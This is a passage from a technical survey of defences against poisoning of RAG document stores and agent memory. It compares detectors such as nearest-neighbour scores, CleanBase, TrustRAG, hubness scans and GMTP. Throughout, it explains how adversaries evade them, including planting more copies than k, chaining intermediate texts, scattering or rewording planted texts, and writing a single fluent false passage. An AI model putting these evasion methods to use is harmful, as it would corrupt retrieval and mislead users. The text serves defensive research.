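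PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, and Jung and colleagues planted ten in the tests described earlier. Texts planted for the same question tend to be neighbours, as the *GuardRAG* figures showed. If all five PoisonedRAG texts are in the reference set, each has four others nearby, so an operator who rechecks the store needs k to be at least 5 for the score to reach a genuine document. A sixth text planted for the same question would have five planted neighbours, so checking it requires k to be at least 6. With ten planted texts in the set, these minimums rise to 10 and 11.

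Other attacks, including SilentRetrieval and *DenialRAG* (2026), use a single text per question. Such a text has no copies near it, so even k = 1 can reveal it if it is far from genuine documents. Raising k does not protect against an adversary who knows k and can add more copies.

A larger k causes more false alarms on subjects with few texts, because the detector treats a new text as normal only once the corpus holds at least k similar ones. With k = 11, chosen to withstand ten planted texts, a new leaflet gets a high score whenever the hospital has ten or fewer leaflets on its subject and nothing else similar.

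One compromise is to count at most one neighbour from each source, so that ten texts from one account count as one. This fails if the adversary can open several accounts, and it makes false alarms more likely on subjects that only one department writes about.

Planted texts can also distort calibration. If ten of 999 reference documents are isolated planted texts that score above 0.60, a threshold set at the tenth-highest score also rises above 0.60. An adversary who controls 1% of the reference set can thus disable a 1% threshold. A threshold based on the mean and standard deviation moves less. If the ordinary scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, ten planted scores of 0.60 raise a threshold set three standard deviations above the mean from 0.35 to about 0.40.

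### Shifting the reference gradually

Many operators will want to add accepted documents to the reference set so that it keeps up with the store. If they do this automatically, an adversary can submit texts that the detector barely accepts, each of which shifts the reference set enough for the detector to accept a stranger text next.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this goes for a detector that flags any point more than a radius r from the average of past data. The adversary's best move is to place each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the eventual attack. If the average covers a window of fixed size n, each point moves it by r/n, so i points move it by i/n radii. If the detector keeps all past data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the total shift is at most

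ln(1 + i/n).

Removing the oldest point, a random one or the one nearest to the new point also makes the shift roughly proportional to the number of planted points. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the adversary needs this many:

| Shift of the average | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 500 | 649 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
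| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Keeping everything is safer, but a detector with a long memory adapts slowly to genuine change.

These numbers assume that the adversary supplies all new data. If the adversary supplies only a share ν, genuine data pull the average back. On average, the planted points push it forward in proportion to ν, and the genuine ones pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν) times the shift so far. The two effects balance at a shift of

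ν / (1 − ν) radii,

and the average shift can't exceed this value however long the attack lasts. It is 0.05 radii for a share of 5%, 0.25 for 20%, and a full radius for 50%. The result assumes that genuine data stay centred on their original average and that the detector keeps accepting them.

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on 2,950 genuine web requests and 20 classes of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an adversary would have needed to control 5.5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated adversary failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

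Later work extended such attacks to other detectors that are repeatedly retrained on new data. *BEBP* (2018) describes how samples placed near a detector's boundary shift that boundary towards the attacks over several rounds of retraining, making detection much worse. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning of neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and are retrained on a mixture of old and new data.

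The nearest-neighbour score may be easier to manipulate than a score based on the corpus average, even though it has no average to shift. With k = 1, each accepted text becomes a new reference point, so an adversary can build a chain of texts that leads away from the clean corpus. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 18.2°, so getting 90° away from the nearest clean document takes five steps, with four intermediate texts before the final one. With a threshold of 0.3, each step can be 45.6°, and one intermediate text is enough. With larger k, the adversary needs about k texts for each intermediate step, so k = 5 and a threshold of 0.05 would take about 20 intermediate texts.

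Unlike Kloft and Laskov's numbers, these don't depend on the size of the clean corpus or on the adversary's share of new documents. They come from geometry alone, and an adversary would still have to write texts whose embeddings fall at the right points. But the intermediate texts don't have to be false or reach any user, so fact-checking wouldn't necessarily stop them.

Gowda's detector, which compares new entries with a rolling history of users' queries, has a similar weakness. Gowda proves that it catches some attacks with certainty, but notes that the guarantee fails if a colluding user fills the history with crafted queries.

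### Rules for updating the reference set

The document store and the reference set can be different collections. A document in the store can be used for answers without counting as a neighbour when later documents are checked. The operator can therefore accept documents quickly and still be strict about what enters the reference set.

A **frozen reference** never changes automatically, which rules out gradual shifting. But it causes false alarms because, for example, it still lacks dental leaflets a year after the clinic opens. The operator can issue a new version at intervals, after people have reviewed the additions, and recalibrate the threshold. Adding a few reviewed leaflets is enough to make similar ones look normal, as long as there are at least k. Freezing doesn't protect against texts planted before the first version.

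**Provenance rules** let the reference set grow only from sources that the operator controls or has verified. A hospital might admit leaflets from its own editorial office and exclude scraped web pages. Outsiders then can't build a chain of texts, but an insider or someone who takes over a trusted account can. Kumar and Sahaym assume that a separate system authenticates every source, and their threat model excludes fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources. In their data, the source alone identified every poisoned document, so they don't count their results with source trust as evidence of detection. They also limit how much a source's good record can loosen the threshold, which is sensible because an adversary can submit harmless documents first to earn trust.

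**Delayed admission** keeps accepted documents out of the reference set for a fixed period. This gives users time to report errors and lets the operator look for groups of similar texts that arrived one by one, though the delay detects nothing by itself. It also slows down a chain, since each step has to wait until the previous one enters the reference set. With a delay of 30 days, four intermediate steps take at least 120 days. However, genuine documents on a new subject keep causing false alarms during the delay.

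Kloft and Laskov propose collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and checking the false positive rate before the detector learns from the data. If the rate is too high, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe state. In their tests, 0.5% was a reasonable limit for a detector that normally flagged 0.1% of genuine requests. The check works for their detector because moving the accepted region leaves some genuine data outside it.

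The nearest-neighbour score lacks this warning sign. At a fixed k and threshold, adding a document to the reference set can never increase another document's distance to its k-th neighbour, so the false positive rate cannot rise. An operator can instead keep a fixed set of texts that should look unusual, such as off-topic articles and known injections, and score them before and after every update. A sudden drop in a text's score means that new reference documents are close to it. The operator can then inspect those documents and restore the previous reference set if necessary. The test covers only the regions around the chosen texts, so it would miss a chain that leads elsewhere.

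## Detectors that look for unusual closeness

Near-copies of a planted text can hide later copies from a nearest-neighbour score, but the operator can also look for the similarity between them. Targeted poison is often unusually close to other text, such as other texts planted for the same question, the question itself, or many unrelated queries. Detectors that look for this closeness treat high similarity as suspicious, the reverse of a distance score.

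### Tight groups in the document store

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, search for groups of texts written for the same question. Their detector screens the whole store before anyone uses it and needs no clean corpus. It works in three steps:

1. Link each document to its k most similar documents by cosine similarity, with k = 10.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in a random half of these links, and remove every link whose similarity doesn't exceed μ + 2.5σ.
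3. Flag every document in a clique, which is a group of at least three documents that all have links to each other.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and documents A, B and C have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. They form a clique, so the detector flags all three. Document D has a similarity of 0.94 to A but only 0.88 to B and C. D keeps only its link to A, so the detector does not flag it. Without step 2, the detector flagged over 99% of clean documents, because almost every document has some neighbours that are also neighbours of each other.

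Jin and colleagues tested the method on six collections of 5,183 to 5.4 million documents. They compared it with PromptGuard and DataSentinel, two published detectors that examine each text separately for injected instructions. The table gives averages over the collections:

| | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean documents flagged | 1.6% to 1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |
| Missed: instruction injections (five types) | 0% to 2.0% | 0% to 0.1% | 19.0% to 69.8% |
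| Missed: PoisonedRAG, basic | 5.7% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
| Missed: PoisonedRAG, machine-optimised | 34.2% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
| Missed: GASLITE | 0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
| Missed: Phantom | 16.5% | 29.4% | 99.2% |

Phantom's texts take effect only when a query contains a certain trigger word. DataSentinel does badly on PoisonedRAG's texts because they contain false statements instead of instructions. CleanBase catches most of them because the five texts for each question resemble each other. Machine optimisation brings each text closer to the question but doesn't keep the texts similar to one another, so CleanBase misses more of them. It missed 72.6% of the optimised texts on Natural Questions.

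A planted text is more likely to belong to a clique when its group is larger. Suppose each pair of planted texts has a 90% chance of keeping its link, independently of the other pairs. In a group of three, all three links survive 73% of the time. In a group of five, each text has a 99% chance of belonging to some clique. If the chance per pair is 50%, these figures fall to 12.5% for the group of three and 47% for the group of five.

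One or two planted texts can't form a clique by themselves, and CleanBase did not reduce the attack's success when so few were planted. Planting fewer texts also weakens the attack. For basic PoisonedRAG on a collection of financial questions, success without a defence fell from 42% with five texts to 29% with two. But Qian's tests showed that a single well-written text can still be effective.

A scattered group is also hard to find. CleanBase missed 20.3% of the texts on average when a language model reworded the basic texts to make them differ. It missed 96.1% when an adversary who knew the detector's encoder optimised the texts to be close to the question but far from each other. Without a defence, this scattering reduced the attack's average success from 48.8% to 38.7%. CleanBase lowered it only slightly further, to 37.3%.

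The choice of encoder can affect detection as much as the adversary's effort does. For basic PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the injected texts with a version of Contriever trained on search questions, 41.6% with the original Contriever, and 92.6% with ANCE, another retrieval encoder. An operator would need sample attacks to discover such a difference.

False alarms remain a problem because the stores are so large. On Natural Questions, the detector catches 452 of the 500 basic PoisonedRAG texts, but its false positive rate of 1.8% means it also flags about 48,000 clean documents. Less than 1% of the flagged documents are poisoned. Jin and colleagues delete all the flagged documents and argue that this does little harm, because other documents contain the same information. For ordinary test questions, the average share of relevant documents retrieved fell only from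 53.9% to 53.6%.

Jin and colleagues also wrote questions about documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged. For these, the share fell from 93.8% to 85.0% with CleanBase. PromptGuard alone had probably flagged most of those documents, so the loss must be greater for the ones that CleanBase deleted. Answer quality hardly changed with CleanBase, but they measured it by the embedding similarity between each answer and a reference answer, which is too coarse to show whether an answer gives the right date or dose. With PromptGuard, the system retrieved only 10.3% of the relevant documents, yet this measure fell only from 83.4 to 73.8.

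If the detector deletes unusually close documents automatically, a hospital with three nearly identical leaflets on different doses of one drug could lose all three. An attacker could also plant two near-copies of a genuine document to make the detector delete the original along with them. Reviewing each group as a whole would be safer.

### Removing clusters after retrieval

TrustRAG applies a similar idea to the passages retrieved for one query. It clusters them, removes any cluster that is suspiciously tight, and then compares the remaining passages with the language model's internal knowledge.

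Jung and colleagues measured how this affects answers when there is no attack. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions. NeoQA is about fictional events, so the model can answer only from the retrieved documents. HotpotQA is older and covers facts that the model may have learned in training.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.48% | 12.78% |
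| Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Accuracy with no documents | 3.28% | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG cancelled about 90% of the accuracy gained from retrieval. On HotpotQA, it lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, almost half of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added. When a model can partly answer a benchmark from memory, the drop in accuracy understates the harm done by such a filter.

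Jung and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99, but accuracy on NeoQA stayed between 4.32% and 12.62%. With CamoDocs texts in the store, TrustRAG removed fewer documents (55.19%), but the attack still succeeded for 23.25% of the questions.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* reports similar losses with Llama 2 7B. Without an attack, TrustRAG reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 36.0% on Natural Questions and from 45.0% to 25.5% on MS MARCO. Good passages for one question resemble each other, so a filter that flags similarity also discards corroborating evidence. CleanBase avoids much of this loss by judging similarity against links across the whole store instead of within one set of results.

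### Neighbours of too many queries

Some attackers try to reach as many users as possible. Chang, Habler and Narajala, writing for Cisco, describe documents engineered to appear in the results for thousands of unrelated queries. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points naturally become hubs, meaning they are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. An attacker can also create a hub deliberately. In an experiment on image search, a hub built from 100 queries became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

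The technical paper behind Cisco's tool is by Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. The tool runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them copied from random document embeddings and half from the centres of clusters of documents. It retrieves the 20 nearest documents for each query and counts how often each document appears, giving more weight to high ranks and short distances. It then compares a document's count h with the median count:

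z = (h − median) / MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the counts from their own median. (Some versions multiply it by a constant.) Suppose five documents have counts of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the hub gets z = 38. An ordinary z-score would be only 2.0, because the hub itself raises the mean and standard deviation.

The tool also measures how widely a document's appearances are spread over topics. It groups the queries into n clusters and computes the share pⱼ of the document's appearances that comes from each cluster. The spread is

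−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n.

This score is 0 if all of a document's appearances come from one cluster and 1 if every cluster contributes equally. With ten clusters, a document whose appearances are split equally between two of them scores 0.30. Hubs built to attract all kinds of queries averaged 0.92, while those aimed at one topic averaged 0.06.

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs among about 5,000 images. Nine scored in the top 10 and all ten in the top 20. In a collection of finance texts, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores. The planted items were vectors computed directly in embedding space, not written texts.

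A further check adds small random changes to the queries and counts again. The tool treats a document as more suspicious if its count stays the same. Hubs made by averaging document embeddings were unstable, with changes of up to 68%, compared with less than 4% for the optimised hubs. Habler and colleagues conclude that the check catches the averaged hubs, but their scoring rule, as described, should make unstable hubs look less suspicious.

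To estimate false alarms, they scanned a million clean passages from MS MARCO. None scored 10 or more, while the hubs planted in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. This suggests that a threshold between 10 and 13 could work, although the scores come from different collections. If the scan also used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, at least 80% of the passages never appeared in the results. The median and MAD of the appearance counts would then both be zero, and the tool would need another measure of spread. Matching the average of 40 appearances per document in the 5,000-item tests would take two million queries.

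A general scan can miss hubs confined to one topic. Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless hubs that attracted all kinds of queries. The harmless hubs filled the top ten places in the ranking, so an operator who reviewed only those would have found none of the attacks, even though the AUROC was 0.995. Scanning with queries from the target topic alone found all ten. An operator who doesn't know the target has to scan every topic and review the alarms from each scan. A PoisonedRAG text may appear for only one question and its close variants, so it never becomes a hub. The paper leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

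Whether a hub would stand out in a nearest-neighbour score depends on the encoder. For unit vectors, the point with the highest total cosine similarity to a set of queries is their average, scaled to length 1. If random texts have an average cosine of c with each other, the average of many texts has a cosine of about √c with a typical text. Parupudi's measurements imply that a hub made by averaging 200 texts would be at a distance of about 0.87 from a typical document with all-mpnet-base but only 0.16 with E5-large. A hub could therefore be a clear outlier with all-mpnet-base and look ordinary with E5-large.

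### Entries close to past queries

A text that targets one question needs neither companions nor a wide reach, but it still has to be close to the question. Gowda's detector for the memory of AI agents, whose threshold was discussed earlier, looks for this closeness. It keeps a history of users' queries and gives each new entry the score

½ × (highest cosine similarity to any past query) + ½ × (average cosine similarity to all past queries).

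The highest similarity should reveal an entry aimed at one query, and the average should reveal one aimed at many. An entry that scores above the threshold doesn't enter the memory. Genuine entries can also score high, as a page of frequently asked questions might if it quotes users' wording.

Gowda's gradient coupling theorem explains why such a detector is hard to evade by moving a text gradually through embedding space. Let R be an entry's similarity to the nearest past query, and let the detection score be D = g(R), where g is a smooth function with a positive slope g′. By the chain rule,

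∇D = g′(R) · ∇R.

The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Since g′ is positive, D and R rise fastest in the same direction, so a small movement that lowers the detection score also lowers the similarity the adversary needs for retrieval.

The theorem also has a converse. If the detection score does not always increase with R, some point in embedding space is closer to the query than another but looks less suspicious. A sphere is connected, so a path leads from the more suspicious point to the closer, less suspicious one.

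Distance from a clean corpus is a score of this unprotected kind. On the globe from earlier, the question is at the North Pole and the nearest clean document is 60° from it on the zero meridian. A poisoned text 70° from the pole, at a longitude of 90°, has a similarity of 0.34 to the question and a distance of 0.83 from the clean document. Moving the text to 55° from the pole and a longitude of 10° makes it easier to retrieve, because its similarity to the question rises to 0.57, and harder to detect, because its distance from the clean document falls to 0.015.

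The theorem gives the direction of the trade-off but not its size. If a text has a similarity of 0.78 to the question and the last document in the top k has 0.45, the text's similarity can fall by up to 0.33 and the text will stay in the top k. Gowda therefore also derives a condition that guarantees detection. The planted entry must be closer to the query than any clean reference entry by a sufficient margin, and the target query must be in the history.

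The score Gowda uses doesn't fully satisfy the theorem, because it includes the average similarity. For example, an entry with a highest similarity of 0.60 and an average of 0.40 scores 0.50, while one with 0.65 and 0.30 scores 0.475, even though it is closer to its query. Gowda acknowledges that the coupling is weaker for the combined score and proves a version of it under an additional assumption.

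The main tests used 1,000 synthetic memory entries, such as reminders and user preferences, with 50 clean entries for calibration and κ = 2:

| Attack | Planted entries | AUROC | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 5 | 0.870 | 0.00 |
| MINJA | 10 | 0.914 | 0.40 |
| InjecMEM | 15 | 0.816 | 0.20 |

The average AUROC was 0.867 and the false positive rate was zero, but most of the planted entries went undetected. AgentPoison takes effect when a query contains a trigger phrase. When Gowda calibrated the detector with queries containing the trigger, it caught every AgentPoison entry without false positives. An operator would get this result only if the query history already included such queries.

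After small wording changes, 80% to 100% of the planted entries evaded the detector, and the system still retrieved them as often as before. However, 60% to 100% had already evaded it under plain calibration. If the conditions were the same, the changes reduced the detection rate by 20 percentage points for MINJA and InjecMEM, and could not reduce it for AgentPoison because it was already zero. The changes moved the similarities by only 0.01 to 0.02, which was enough to push some entries below the detection threshold but not out of the search results.

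### Token probabilities and cross-encoders

Other signals can reveal a poisoned text even when its embedding looks normal. GMTP, the method from *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, searches retrieved passages for words that seem to be there only to please the retriever. It works as follows:

1. Use gradients to measure how strongly each token affects the passage's similarity to the query, and keep up to ten of the most influential tokens.
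2. Hide each of these tokens in turn and have BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words, estimate the probability of the original token.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the passage if this average is below a tenth of the usual value for clean passages, estimated from 1,000 clean examples.

If the usual value is 0.40, the threshold is 0.04. A passage with an average of 0.01 contains influential words that hardly fit their context, so the filter removes it.

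In tests on three question sets with the retriever DPR, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted texts. The attacks were machine-optimised PoisonedRAG, Phantom, and AdvDecoding, which uses a language model to keep its optimised text more fluent. A filter based on whole-text perplexity did about as well on PoisonedRAG and Phantom but caught only 21% to 62% of the AdvDecoding texts. Examining only the influential tokens probably helps because a few odd words have little effect on the perplexity of a whole passage.

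GMTP also removes some useful passages. When there was no attack, a standard measure of ranking quality on MS MARCO fell by 23% to 33%, depending on the test. GMTP reduced answer accuracy less than TrustRAG did. In the PoisonedRAG experiment on Natural Questions, clean accuracy fell from 59.5% to 56.5%.

This signal complements a distance score because it can detect a few optimised words inside an on-topic passage. But it needs the query and access to the retriever's gradients, so it can't run when a document enters the store unless the operator supplies likely questions. It is also unlikely to detect a false passage in ordinary language, where every influential word fits its context. The basic form of PoisonedRAG, which starts with a natural question, might go undetected for the same reason.

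Many systems rerank search results with a cross-encoder, which scores relevance by processing the question and passage together, whereas embedding-based retrieval encodes them separately. This score is a weak defence because poisoned texts are written to be relevant. In Jung and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded on 63.1% of questions after reranking, and the CamoDocs attack on 57.9%.

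The network's activations, the intermediate numbers it uses to compute the relevance score, could be more informative than the score itself. Two passages can get the same score for different reasons, for example because one explains the answer and the other repeats the question. An operator could train a classifier on the activations for known clean and poisoned passages, or measure how far the activations for a new question and passage are from those for clean pairs. The classifier would need examples of attacks and might fail on unfamiliar ones. Measuring distance wouldn't require attack examples, but it would still detect unusual text rather than false text. RevPRAG instead looks for signs of poisoning in the activations of the language model that writes the answer.

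### Combining detectors

Detectors are worth combining if they miss different attacks. Suppose one catches 60% of planted texts and another catches 40%. If we flag every text that either one detects, we catch between 60% and 100%, depending on how much their detections overlap, or 76% if they are independent. Their false positive rates can add up too.

In tests by Habler and colleagues, combining two signals that measure different aspects of the same attack improved detection. Counting appearances alone put eight of the ten hubs among the ten highest-scoring images, and adding the spread over topics put all ten there. The full set of signals found nine. With only ten hubs, a difference of one or two is weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

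Jin and colleagues combined CleanBase with MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist injected instructions. The average attack success rate for machine-optimised PoisonedRAG was 43.0% with MetaSecAlign alone, 29.5% with CleanBase alone and 24.7% with both. For the basic version, adding MetaSecAlign to CleanBase reduced the rate only from 8.3% to 7.2%. This small reduction is plausible, since training a model to ignore injected instructions does not obviously teach it to reject a false statement presented as fact.

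Gowda reports that a combination of three other checks caught every planted entry with no false positives. One of them, which looks for a watermark (a hidden statistical mark that the operator adds to all legitimate entries), achieved the same result alone. The combination didn't include the detector for closeness to past queries, so its perfect score doesn't show whether adding that detector would help. Gowda notes that watermarking fails when an agent stores text automatically, because the operator then doesn't control what gets the mark.

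Adding features based on character sequences to the query-closeness score raised the true positive rate for InjecMEM from 0.20 to 0.60 on the original entries and from 0.00 to 0.40 on the reworded ones. Character sequences change when the wording does, even if the embedding barely changes.

None of these combinations includes a nearest-neighbour score against a clean corpus, so the gain from adding one is unknown. In principle, it should work well with a query-closeness score, because a text that copies the question to rank higher may move away from the clean documents. To evade both scores, an adversary would have to stay near the clean documents without getting unusually close to the question. A single fluent passage with one false claim can do this, as genuine answers do. Such a passage also has no similar passages for CleanBase to find, attracts too few queries to be a hub, and contains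 no strange words for GMTP to detect.
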